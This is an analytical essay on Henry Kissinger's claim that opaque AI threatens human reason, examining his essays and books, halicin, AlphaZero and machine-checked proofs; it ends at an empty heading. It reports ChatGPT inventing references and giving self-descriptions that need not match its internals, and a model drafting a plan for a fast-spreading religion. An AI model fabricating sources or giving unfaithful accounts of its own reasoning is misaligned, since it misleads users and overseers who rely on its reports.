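# Henry Kissinger's "How the Enlightenment Ends" and the claim that AI threatens human reason

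## The 2018 essay and its argument from history

*How the Enlightenment Ends* is an essay on artificial intelligence that Henry Kissinger published in The Atlantic in June 2018. Kissinger argued that AI systems reach results in ways people cannot follow, and that a civilization that comes to rely on those results will lose the practice of reasoning on which it rests. He was 95 and known for serving Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. His record in the Vietnam War and his Nobel Peace Prize remain controversial. He was born in Germany to a Jewish family that escaped to the United States in 1938, as Losey recounts in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* (2025), and he taught at Harvard before he entered government. He acknowledged in the essay that he had no training in computing.

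### How Kissinger came to the subject

Kissinger described his interest in AI as an accident. In the essay, he recalls that he was about to skip a session on AI at "a conference on transatlantic issues", but the opening of the talk, about a computer program that would soon challenge champions at the board game Go, kept him in his seat. He gave a livelier version in December 2021, at the Council on Foreign Relations' Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology. He said that Eric Schmidt, who was Google's executive chairman at the time of the conference and whom he did not know well, had stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in.

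He also had an older grievance against Google. In an interview for TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, he recalled telling an audience at the company that he considered it a threat to civilization. He objected that one firm could supply the public's information and adjust it to what the public wanted or found plausible, so that "the truth became relative." The 2018 essay uses almost the same words in a passage on search engines. After the conference, Schmidt set up seminars of four or five people that met every three or four weeks. Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist who became dean of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), joined them later.

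Accounts disagree about the year of the talk. The 2018 essay dates it to "three years ago," which means 2015. Kissinger told an MIT audience in February 2019 that the conference took place in 2016, according to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019). TIME also gives 2016 and identifies the event as the Bilderberg conference, an annual private meeting of politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America. Bove's Fortune article, *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers* (2023), takes the date from TIME and adds that Schmidt invited Kissinger to the conference. TIME reports only that Schmidt persuaded him to attend the talk.

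Bilderberg's own agendas point to 2015 rather than 2016. The 2015 meeting ran from June 11 to 14 in Telfs, Austria, and the organizers listed artificial intelligence among the topics, as DW's *Ripe for conspiracy theorists?* (2015) reports. AI comes first in the agenda that The Washington Times (2015) quoted. The agenda that Bilderberg Meetings (2016) published for the Dresden meeting of June 9 to 12, 2016, has ten topics, including "technological innovation", but does not mention AI by name.

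The participant lists do not settle the year, because Kissinger, Schmidt and Demis Hassabis attended both the 2015 and 2016 meetings. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that built the Go program AlphaGo. All three names appear in Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Liste der Bilderberg-Teilnehmer veröffentlicht* (2015) and in the 2016 list reproduced in *The List — Bilderberg 2016* (Dykes, 2016). Kissinger never named the speaker in the essay, and Bilderberg's rules forbid participants to do so. In 2015 the Guardian presumed that the guests from Google and DeepMind would lead the AI session, according to a passage quoted in Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don't Know) About This Year's Bilderberg Meeting*.

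The program's history is better evidence. Kissinger writes that AlphaGo's victories came in the months after the speech, and the most famous of them, over the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, was in March 2016. A speaker in June 2015 could fairly say that the machine would soon take on the champions, but by June 2016 it had already beaten Lee. So 2015 is much more likely, and 2016 looks like a slip of Kissinger's memory that journalists repeated.

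### The argument in five steps

The Enlightenment was the European movement of the 17th and 18th centuries that made reason and evidence, not religious authority, the test of belief. Kissinger also calls its era the Age of Reason. *The Metamorphosis*, a 2019 follow-up he wrote with Schmidt and Huttenlocher for The Atlantic, gives a short account of it. Medieval Europeans, in this account, understood the universe as God's creation and events as expressions of God's will. When the Christian Church split, Europe needed another unifying idea, and philosophers supplied reason, experiment and a practical approach to problems.

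Kissinger did not number the steps of his 2018 argument, and he scattered long runs of unanswered questions among them. Put in order, they are these:

1. The printing press, invented in the 15th century, let the search for empirical knowledge displace church doctrine. The Age of Reason gradually replaced the Age of Religion, and it produced the thoughts and actions that shaped the present world order.
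2. AI reaches results that people cannot explain. Its algorithms are mathematical interpretations of data, and they "do not explain the underlying reality that produces them."
3. People will accept these results as they stand, or try to imitate the process behind them. Either way they treat a mathematical process as if it were thought.
4. Societies will then lose the means to interpret their world "in terms that are meaningful to them," and people will lose the capacity that Kissinger considers the essence of human cognition.
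5. The technology has no guiding philosophy, and its builders have no strong incentive to find one. The United States should therefore make the question a national priority, beginning with a presidential commission.

Between the sections on history and AI, Kissinger discusses the internet, which he treats as a preview of AI's effects. He writes that users retrieve and manipulate information but seldom ask what it means, and that search engines tailor results to their preferences. He also says that social media surrounds users with other people's opinions, leaving them little solitude to form their own convictions, and that political leaders have no time to reflect because they are under pressure from many small groups with narrow grievances. He cites no studies for these claims, though they are nearly all the support he offers for the claim that people will accept or imitate what machines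 produce. The essay addresses that point directly in only one sentence, which warns that "we are in danger," and gives no example of a person or institution that has given up reasoning in this way.

Kissinger is also inconsistent about whether the technology or the philosophy came first. Early in the essay, he says the printing press made the Age of Reason possible. Near the end, he writes that the Enlightenment "started with essentially philosophical insights spread by a new technology," and that the present age has reversed the order, with a technology "in search of a guiding philosophy." But the press was some two centuries old when the Enlightenment began. Europe in 1500 also had a powerful new technology and no settled idea of what it would do to belief, so on Kissinger's own dates the present predicament is less unusual than he makes it. He drew the contrast more carefully in the TIME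 interview, where he said that Galileo and the other pioneers had a prevailing philosophy, the religious one, against which to test their thinking, and that today's technologists have none. That version fits the chronology, but it rests on a sweeping judgment about the modern world that he does not defend.

Kissinger also writes that civilizations have always had ways to explain the world, and he lists religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the 19th century and ideology in the 20th. By this count, reason stopped being the ruling explanation long before computers existed. The list still supports his argument, because people devised each of those explanations and other people could learn, dispute and teach them. AI would break that pattern if it left societies relying on results that nobody could explain. This claim is stronger than the one in the title, and it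 does not depend on the Enlightenment having lasted until 2018.

### The three concerns and their examples

Kissinger names three "areas of special concern." One is that AI may achieve unintended results because it lacks the context to interpret what people tell it to do. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Its designers meant it to chat amiably like a 19-year-old girl, but it soon produced racist and sexist messages. Kissinger concedes that some technologists blamed a badly planned experiment, but he takes the case to show that people do not agree on what counts as offensive and so can hardly specify it for a machine. His larger fear is that small deviations from what people intended might accumulate "into catastrophic departures."

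He worries next that AI may change human thought and values even when it does exactly what people want. His example is AlphaGo, which won with moves that no player had thought of. Kissinger writes that people had played Go for several purposes, one of which was to learn strategies that might apply elsewhere in life. The program's only purpose was to win, so its success changed what the game was for. He has a similar worry about children, who might learn their values from talking with a machine.

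Kissinger's remaining concern, and the most important to his argument, is that AI may reach its goals without being able to explain how. His best illustration is the driverless car from earlier in the essay, which must hit either a grandparent or a child. He imagines that if someone later asked the car for its reasons, it could truthfully answer only that it did not know, or that the questioner would not understand, because its makers had trained it to act and not to explain.

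At MIT in 2019, Kissinger gave another driving example. He said that self-driving cars inch forward at a red light although nothing in their instructions tells them to. *The Tech* added a bracketed correction explaining that either programmers put the behavior in directly or the cars learned it from data on human drivers who do the same. *The Metamorphosis* still presented the behavior as a mystery later that year. The example is weak because engineers may be able to explain behavior that puzzles an onlooker.

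AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that plays chess, is the better case. It learned through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, without records of human games. The program starts with the rules and plays more or less at random. After each batch of games, it adjusts its internal numbers to make choices that led to wins more likely and choices that led to losses less likely. Its opponent improves as it does, and the cycle can run through millions of games. Kissinger reports that after a few hours of self-play, AlphaZero reached a level that had taken human players 1,500 years, and that its style was new to chess.

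Kissinger seems to have read AlphaZero's method back into the conference talk, since he writes that the Go program received the basic rules and then taught itself by practice. AlphaGo had also trained on human games. The summary of a talk by Hassabis (2017), in *Learning from first principles*, describes an approach that included "deep learning over many human games." The mistake has little effect on Kissinger's argument, because AlphaZero did learn without human games and did find strong moves that experts thought strange or wrong. However, *The Metamorphosis* reports that chess experts had begun to study AlphaZero's games in the hope of using its ideas in their own play. This counts against his argument, because although the experts were imitating the program in a sense, they look more like people learning from it than people giving up their own reasoning.

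### Two inconsistencies

Kissinger distinguishes AI from older kinds of automation by saying that automation deals with means while AI "deals with ends; it establishes its own objectives." His own examples contradict this. AlphaGo "knows only one purpose: to win," and DeepMind's engineers chose that purpose. He also says that AI will probably win "any game assigned to it." A year later, *The Metamorphosis* dropped the idea. The three authors wrote that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals" and that it performs well-specified tasks. They presented the article as a continuation of the 2018 essay but did not mention the change.

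Kissinger could defend a weaker claim, that a program with a fixed goal may settle on intermediate aims that nobody specified. He came close to saying this in the TIME interview, when he imagined a weapon sent against one target that selects another because it fits its criteria better. The weapon is choosing a means, or at most interpreting its orders. With this weaker claim, Kissinger would have to give up the contrast between means and ends, and with it the claim that AI is "inherently unstable" because it shapes its own achievements. His main argument would be almost unaffected, because a machine can pursue exactly the goal its makers gave it through steps they cannot follow.

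The other inconsistency is harder to settle. Kissinger suggests that "artificial intelligence" may be a misnomer, since these machines perform "unprecedented memorization and computation" rather than think. A few paragraphs earlier, he asks what would become of human consciousness if AI surpassed its "explanatory power." A device that only stores and calculates explains nothing, so it is hard to see how it could explain better than people do.

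The two passages are consistent if Kissinger means that machines will go beyond what humans can explain without offering explanations of their own. His worry about AI that cannot give its rationale supports that reading. This is also the darker possibility, because people could learn from a machine that explained the world better than they did, but could only accept the answers of one that was merely right. "Memorization" is still a poor description of AlphaZero, whose developers gave it no games to memorize. The claim that AI does not think is about AI in 2018, and Kissinger rested more of his argument on it than he needed to. If later machines give reasons that people can check, his fear will be unfounded, whether or not anyone calls what they do thinking.

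### Yuk Hui's reply

Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology, made the fullest challenge to Kissinger's history in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019). Hui accepts that technology spread Enlightenment thought around the world, but objects that Kissinger leaves out the Enlightenment's role as a political movement. European powers used navigational and military technology to colonize other continents, and they brought with them values that they called universal and that placed the West at the center of history. Hui also points out that Kissinger tells engineers to study history and philosophy without saying whose.

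This is a fair criticism of the claim that the Age of Reason shaped the world order. If conquest and trade did much to shape that order, it never rested on shared reasoning alone, and it need not fall because people can no longer explain what their machines produce. Kissinger's own essay touches on this missing history when it mentions the Incas, whom a Spanish army conquered. He asks whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who were faced with a Spanish culture they found incomprehensible and awe-inspiring.

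Hui then denies that the Enlightenment has ended. In his view, technology embodies a form of rationality, and its acceleration continues the Enlightenment. Technology has "become its own philosophy." If that is right, it is wrong to describe technology as in search of a philosophy, because it already has one: a belief in efficiency and in a single line of progress along which every country must race. Hui sees the call for a national AI effort as an expression of this belief, and connects it with the fear that China, having adopted Western technology, will now overtake the West.

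Hui traces the essay's mood to Kissinger's undergraduate thesis at Harvard, "The Meaning of History," which dealt with Immanuel Kant, the historian Arnold Toynbee and the German writer Oswald Spengler, who argued in *The Decline of the West* that civilizations grow and die like organisms. "Transitoriness is the fate of existence," the young Kissinger wrote. Hui reads the 2018 essay as the same thought applied to the Enlightenment, with AI causing the decline. Kissinger more or less confirmed the link two years after Hui's reply, when TIME asked why AI mattered to him. He began with the thesis and said its subject had occupied his life.

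The link to Spengler explains why Kissinger was so quick to conclude that an age was ending. It does not show that he was wrong, since Spengler's ideas could have led him to a true belief. He was not simply a fatalist either. His thesis weighed freedom as well as determinism, and the essay ends with a plea to act before it is too late. The stronger sign of fatalism is in *The Metamorphosis*, which calls the AI revolution "unstoppable."

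Hui rightly begins by asking why the growing capacity of machines should mean the end of the Enlightenment at all, and he answers by redefining the Enlightenment as something machines can carry on. He does not examine the middle of Kissinger's argument, which concerns whether people can follow how AI reaches its results, whether they will accept those results anyway, and what happens to a society that does. His view is even compatible with Kissinger's fear that people will stop asking for reasons, since that might happen while rationality flourished in machines, which Hui would count as a continuation of the Enlightenment.

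Hui and Kissinger agree more about the remedy than the tone of Hui's reply suggests. Hui agrees that technology now needs a new guiding philosophy, but he wants several, drawn from the different ways cultures have understood technology. He compares the task to changing a vehicle's direction, while others think only of its speed. He closes by taking Kissinger's claim as an invitation to think further, and he quotes Kissinger's final warning with approval.

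### The later works

Kissinger returned to the argument, always with co-authors, for the rest of his life. *The Metamorphosis* appeared in 2019, and the same three authors expanded it into a book, *The Age of AI*, in 2021. In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, they warned in a Wall Street Journal essay, as Bove reports, that even the creators of such systems do not fully know what the systems can do. On October 13, 2023, Foreign Affairs published "The Path to AI Arms Control," which Kissinger wrote with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. He died on November 29, 2023, aged 100. Losey relays Schmidt's account that Kissinger had finished the last chapter of his final book, *Genesis*, only the week before. The book, written with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, appeared in November 2024.

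## Whether AI gives answers that people cannot explain

Engineers call a system opaque when people can use its results but cannot follow how it reached them. In 2018, Kissinger's evidence of opacity was a chess program and an imaginary car. In the later works, he and his co-authors developed the idea into a theory of knowledge and gave examples that anyone can look up.

### The theory of knowledge in *The Age of AI*

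The 2021 book *The Age of AI* starts from a real change in how engineers build AI. Early researchers tried to write down rules, so a program for recognizing cats needed something like a definition of a cat. In machine learning, the program goes through many pictures of cats and adjusts its internal numbers until it can pick out what the pictures have in common. The book describes this as a turn from "mechanistic rules" to "approximations of reality" and sums it up as "Wittgenstein, not Plato" (quoted in Goodreads' *The Age of AI and Our Human Future Quotes*). Plato thought that all cats share one ideal form. Ludwig Wittgenstein, a 20th-century philosopher, thought that things with the same name may have only overlapping resemblances. This is a good account of why AI can be opaque, because the finished program contains many numbers and no rule that an engineer could read out.

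*The Age of AI* then goes much further, claiming that AI has "detected aspects of reality humans have not detected, or perhaps cannot detect." The book draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that people know the world only as it appears to them, through forms such as space and time that the mind supplies, and never as it is in itself. If human reason has limits of this sort, a different kind of intelligence might have different ones. Sutherlin (2023), in a review also titled *The Age of AI*, had little patience with the book's long series of philosophers, but still thought it worth reading for one set of questions, which includes whether humans and AI perceive "two different, partially overlapping realities."

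Kant's philosophy gives little support to the idea that AI reveals a second reality. He held that no experience shows us things as they are in themselves, and AI programs learn from records of experience, such as photographs, laboratory measurements and text. A program may well find a pattern in those records that nobody had noticed, or one too intricate for anyone to hold in mind, but that would reflect a limit of human attention and memory rather than a second reality. Since the 17th century, instruments have detected things that people cannot, and scientists have learned to reason about what the instruments showed.

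### Knowledge without understanding

*ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, which Kissinger wrote with two co-authors for The Wall Street Journal in 2023, makes a better case. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that can write and answer questions because it has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Enlightenment science, they wrote, advanced in steps, "with each step testable and teachable." AI starts with the answer, and so "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding." Knowledge here means having a correct result, and understanding means being able to explain why it is correct. They also thought that AI combined with human reason would be a more powerful means of discovery than reason alone. The 2018 essay shows little of this hope.

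Their history is too simple, because Enlightenment scientists often knew that something was true long before anyone understood why. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind showed that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, but chemists did not isolate vitamin C until around 1930. Isaac Newton calculated the effects of gravity and declined to guess at its cause. Reason survived because other people could repeat the trial or the calculation. AI would break with that past only if people stopped finding explanations at all, or found them for so few results that they no longer expected them.

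Kissinger and his coauthors also tested ChatGPT. They asked it for "six references on Henry Kissinger's thoughts on technology," and it produced a list of plausible articles in plausible outlets. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the rest were made up. Nobody could explain why ChatGPT produced those particular titles, so its answer was opaque, but the list contained too little knowledge to be an example of knowledge without understanding. Kissinger could easily catch the errors, and so could anyone with a library catalog. Later in the essay, they raise the harder problem of how to question a model's answers "even when we do not know the answers ahead of time."

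The weakest passage concerns quantum theory. Kissinger and his co-authors write that in this theory "observation creates reality" and that before a measurement "nothing can be said to exist." They reason that if machines can also observe, and do so faster than people, machines may speed up the making of reality. But physicists do not agree that observation creates reality; that is at most one disputed reading of the theory. Before a measurement, a particle has a quantum state that fixes the odds of each outcome. Measurement is a physical interaction, and a simple detector performs it as well as a person does. Automatic detectors were recording particles at great speed long before ChatGPT, and a language model that processes text is not measuring particles. They could have made the modest point, without quantum theory, that people who rely on machines to describe the world may come to see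 it differently.

### Three things people may not know

The claim that AI is beyond explanation treats three kinds of ignorance as one. People may not know how a system works inside, they may not know why its result is true, or they may have no way to check whether it is true. Someone can check a calculator's sums with a pencil without knowing how the calculator works, and James Lind could test his cure for scurvy without being able to explain it.

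*The New Human-Machine World* (Berkowitz, 2023), a sympathetic reading of the Journal essay, takes it to mean that knowledge is again becoming "humanly unknowable" and that people will be at the mercy of systems they cannot understand. That would follow only if people could neither explain nor check what the systems produced. Michael Peters comes closer to the difficulty in his part of *AI and the future of humanity* (Peters, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), where he observes that with ChatGPT all testing has to come after the result, whereas testing used to be part of building knowledge. But scientists have always been free to get a hypothesis from anywhere, including a lucky guess, provided they test it afterwards. Peters's point matters more where answers arrive faster than anyone can test them.

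### What the discoverers of halicin knew

Halicin, an antibiotic candidate that MIT researchers found with the help of AI, is one of the main examples in *The Age of AI*. When Schmidt described it at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2021, Kissinger broke in, "But they didn't know why." He said the researchers knew that the drug worked but could not have constructed it without AI, and that this was a different way of thinking from the Enlightenment's.

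*A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which reported the discovery, had been in print since February 2020. The researchers first tested 2,335 molecules in the laboratory to see which stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They used the results to train a neural network, a program that in this case turns a molecule's atoms and bonds into a string of numbers and estimates the chance that the molecule will stop the bacterium's growth. Then they ran the network on a library of 6,111 compounds that other scientists had already investigated as drugs. Of the 99 top-ranked compounds they tested, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with two of the 63 lowest-ranked. The researchers picked halicin from the 51 because it looked unlike the molecules in the training set, had a low predicted toxicity and was already in development for another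 purpose.

Chemists had already made halicin as a possible treatment for diabetes, so Kissinger was wrong that people could not have made it without AI. The network found it by scoring existing molecules in a library of 6,111. Schmidt wrongly described a network that generated candidates and a search through 100 million compounds. The search of 107 million came after halicin and turned up eight other compounds. Ordinary laboratory screening can handle hundreds of thousands of molecules, so people could have searched the smaller library without the network, though it saved time and money.

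Kissinger was right that the network's answer came without an explanation. Stokes and colleagues write that it was "agnostic to the mechanism of action," so they looked for the mechanism themselves. They first tried to breed resistant bacteria, because the mutated genes might have pointed to halicin's target, but no resistant bacteria appeared in 30 days. They then measured which genes *E. coli* turned up or down when exposed to the drug. The genes for movement quickly became less active, a change that earlier research had linked to a loss of voltage across the cell membrane.

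That suggested an attack on the proton motive force, the energy a bacterium stores by maintaining a difference in charge and acidity between the two sides of its membrane. Several tests supported this explanation. Halicin grew weaker as the surroundings became less acidic. It dimmed a fluorescent dye, as expected when the difference in acidity collapses, whereas a drug that breaks the membrane open made the dye brighter. Halicin also counteracted tetracycline, an antibiotic that needs the difference in acidity to enter the cell. The researchers concluded that halicin selectively destroys that difference. MIT News' *Artificial intelligence yields new antibiotic* gave a plain version of this explanation on the day of publication and called the evidence preliminary.

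*The Age of AI* is more cautious than Kissinger was in conversation, stating only that people could not say "precisely" why halicin worked. That claim is defensible. *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug for inhibiting intestinal infections* (2024) describes bacteria that became resistant, with mutations mainly in genes for making proteins, for transport and for a chemical reaction called nitroreduction, so there may be more to the mechanism than the 2020 tests covered. But incomplete knowledge of how a drug works is normal in medicine, and the researchers already had most of an explanation in the paper that announced the discovery. Why the network had given halicin a high score remained unexplained.

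Later projects also tried to close that gap. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* (2026) still lists the "black box" as a common failing of such models, but it describes one project whose method shows which part of a molecule accounts for its score. The researchers tested 39,312 compounds, then used the method to rank about 12 million more. This led to a new class of antibiotic candidates against MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. Felix Wong, one of the researchers, said in the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* that there was "pretty strong evidence" that these molecules also attack the proton motive force.

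In 2025 an AI program proposed an explanation of how an antibiotic works. Researchers at McMaster University and MIT had found the antibiotic, enterololin, which they described in *Nature Microbiology* on October 3, according to Technology Networks' *AI Accurately Predicts How a New IBD Antibiotic Works*. They gave it to DiffDock, a program that predicts how small molecules bind to proteins, and DiffDock predicted that it would bind to a protein complex called LolCDE. The team then bred resistant bacteria and found the mutations in the genes for that complex, as MIT's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* reports. Two other kinds of laboratory test also supported the prediction. DiffDock is itself opaque, but that hardly matters when biologists can test its prediction. Regina Barzilay, whose laboratory built DiffDock, says in MIT Jameel Clinic's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance*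 that this use of AI is still uncommon.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If people could not understand what AI knows, nobody should be able to teach it to them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people unfamiliar concepts from the chess program that Kissinger had used as an example. There was reason to think this possible because McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many familiar human chess concepts in the program's network, even though it was trained by self-play.

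They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for the simplest direction *v* along which the preferred line always scored at least as high as the rejected ones:

minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step,

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's internal numbers along the preferred and rejected lines. The method produced many candidates, some of them already known to chess players and some of use in only one position. To be worth keeping, a concept had to be one that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples. The search for a suitable pupil alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped a further 27.1% of the remainder because the concepts were not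 distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games as compared with human ones.

The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
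|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The researchers call this a proof of concept and acknowledge its weaknesses. The sample was only four people, the later puzzles may have been easier, and the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A "correct" answer also meant the move that AlphaZero had chosen.

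One puzzle shows the kind of understanding the players could gain. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which drew a pawn forward to attack it, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the enemy king, which later lets White give up the queen and still stand better. Anyone who plays chess can follow this explanation. The researchers had more trouble saying what united the puzzles within a concept, and they admit that their descriptions may miss part of it. The grandmasters' new skill could thus be tested and taught, as the Journal essay required, even though nobody could fully put it into words.

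Other programs may be harder to explain. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which account for its greater strength.

### Proofs that a computer can check

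The difference between checking an answer and explaining it is sharper in mathematics than in chess or medicine, because a reader can check a proof without knowing where it came from. In 1976, long before AI models began to write proofs, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that regions sharing a border differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, too many to check by hand, and had a computer work through them. People knew exactly how the program worked, but many mathematicians complained that the proof did not show why four colors are enough.

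Other AI results came as machine-checked proofs, in which a computer program can verify every step. One was OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient approximation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. She could hardly have judged that without grasping its main idea. In November, five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory in particle physics, is mathematically well defined. They also objected that the proof did not properly credit the human work it rested on, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026). To make that objection, the experts had to recognize where the proof's ideas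 came from.

Such proofs are an exception to the Journal essay's prediction that the truth of AI's results "may never become similarly absolute" to that of Enlightenment science. A machine-checked proof is more certain than any experiment. But it also allows the clearest case of Kissinger's gap between knowledge and understanding, because a theorem can pass the checker before anyone understands why it is true. Experts will study the proofs of famous problems to find out why they hold, but if machines prove thousands of lesser theorems, many may never get that attention.

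### When the question is what the machine did

A proof or a laboratory test can settle whether a result is right, but it can't explain why a machine acted as it did, which is what Kissinger's imaginary questioner asked the driverless car. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might look like the explanation the car could not give. The Journal essay already showed some trust in such accounts by reporting "in its own words" what ChatGPT does, although the same essay described how ChatGPT had invented references.

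Two of ChatGPT's other answers in the essay give a reason to be cautious about its descriptions of itself. Asked whether it could predict the future, it replied that it could not make "predictions or forecasts about future events." Asked whether it could make probabilistic judgments, it gave the example of the chance of a certain kind of weather on a given day, which is a forecast. A language model answers questions about itself the way it answers any others, by producing likely text, and that text is not guaranteed to match what happens inside the model. We can't tell from two answers by an early chatbot how often such accounts mislead. The written reasoning of later models may be more faithful, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone.

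Kissinger's claim is strongest when people need to know how an AI reached its answer. A scientist can test a molecule that a model proposes without knowing how the model arrived at it. But a rejected loan applicant, or an officer who must judge why a system picked a target, needs to know the actual reasons for the decision. A plausible explanation generated by the same system may not provide them.

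### The objection that AI was too weak to matter

Some early critics thought the discussion premature. The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (2021) said that AI's great payoff was always expected soon but "never quite arrives." It suggested that skill at chess and Go might reveal more about those games than about AI, and added that GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, often gave silly or wrong answers to simple questions. Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger, the Man Who Nearly Started WWIII, Is Making Bonkers Predictions* (2023) mocked the Journal essay for expecting so much from a chatbot that "can't do elementary level arithmetic."

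Both articles described the AI systems of their day fairly but were wrong about where those systems were going. Less than three years after Gizmodo's joke, an AI program correctly predicted how a new antibiotic works. Their objection was also irrelevant, because a weak system can be just as opaque as a strong one, and its errors may do more harm if people believe it. The Nation's article quotes a better argument from the computer scientist Jonathan Bennett, who thought the real danger was that people would become convinced of AI's superhuman powers and hand over "important reasoning tasks that it is not capable of performing." Machines can now perform many more of those tasks, but Bennett's worry about how readily people would hand them over applies however capable the machines are.

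## Whether people will stop reasoning for themselves

Kissinger's thesis depends on how people will behave, because machines that cannot explain their results would do little harm to human reason if people kept questioning them. He addressed this in half a sentence in 2018, fearing that people would lose the essence of human cognition by imitating AI or "merely accepting the results." Deference, which means accepting a machine's judgment in place of one's own, is often sensible, as when a pilot in fog trusts the altimeter. Kissinger feared a deference so habitual that people would stop asking whether it was justified, and would eventually be unable to find out.

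### What the Journal essay predicted

In a 2023 essay for The Wall Street Journal, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher predicted that ChatGPT's authoritative prose would strengthen automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output more than it deserves. This bias was already a problem with far simpler programs. They wrote that critical thinking, writing and design skills "may atrophy" as people use their machines more and their brains less, and that future leaders might become worse at telling their own insights from what they had absorbed mechanically. They also wondered when doctors would stop feeling comfortable questioning their software.

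Their boldest prediction was "a resurgence in mystic religiosity," with whole groups obeying an authority whose reasoning they could not reach. They thought the closest recent parallel was the hold that 20th-century ideologies had on people. But those ideologies published their reasoning in cheap editions, and the regimes that adopted them had police, so if millions stopped thinking for themselves, it was not because the reasoning was hidden. In a story about AI and religion that Losey relays from Schmidt, Kissinger asked to try the latest models from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei told him to think of a question, and Kissinger asked for the design of a new religion that would spread quickly. The model produced a detailed plan, which astonished him. That is some evidence that AI could help a person found a cult, but very little evidence that people will worship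 AI.

As a remedy, the Journal essay proposes training and "copious practice" in challenging AI's answers. Schools would teach students how to question a machine, and societies would decide which questions to keep for human thought, relying more on cultural norms than on law. But questioning an answer takes knowledge of the subject. A student who has never written a proof will not notice the gap in one, however skeptical she has been taught to be. If people lose their skills, as the essay predicts, they will also lose the ability to challenge AI's answers, so the training would have to include a good deal of work done without AI.

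### *Genesis* on passivity and dignity

*Genesis* (2024), by Kissinger and colleagues, has the fullest treatment of the question. Its three biblically titled parts are "In the Beginning," on discovery, the brain and reality; "The Four Branches," on politics, security, prosperity and science; and "The Tree of Life," a single chapter on strategy. The book repeats the old fear that machines that cannot explain their conclusions might "catalyze a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority," in a passage that Publishers Weekly's reviewer quotes.

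The chapter on prosperity is more optimistic. The authors worry that many people could become passive consumers of what AI produces, but they expect this to pass, since the rich and the retired already live without having to work. In the passages that Losey reproduces, they predict that human instinct will lead most people to avoid "atrophy" and work for pleasure and pride. This is nearly the opposite of the forecast in the Journal essay, which two of the three had co-written. The comparison with the retired is less reassuring than they suppose, because a retired person still has to judge whom to trust, how to vote and what to do about a bad diagnosis, and people might hand those judgments to AI.

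The book's central moral idea is dignity. Kissinger and his co-authors want it defined so that people can tell whether an AI could ever have dignity or stand in for a human being. Their answer is "likely not," because AIs are not born, do not die, feel no fear and have no conceptions of good and evil that are truly theirs. They allow that an AI might belong to a separate category that deserves equal respect. They conclude that human dignity requires keeping and using "the power of conscious choice." This gives them a reason to object to people deferring to a machine even when it is right, a reason the 2018 essay never clearly gave.

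Conscious choice could mean approving every important decision, or it could mean knowingly deciding once to let AI make the rest. *Genesis* leans toward the second meaning in places. It argues that in diplomacy, defense and perhaps elsewhere, only AI can manage some of AI's risks, and that people may come to accept a machine as an impartial third party, as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator. A mediator, however, explains each proposal, and the couple can refuse it. Craig Mundie, the co-author from Microsoft, went further in Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025). He said that people "won't understand it all" and would have to trust these systems as much as they come to trust other people.

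### Whether to change people or machines

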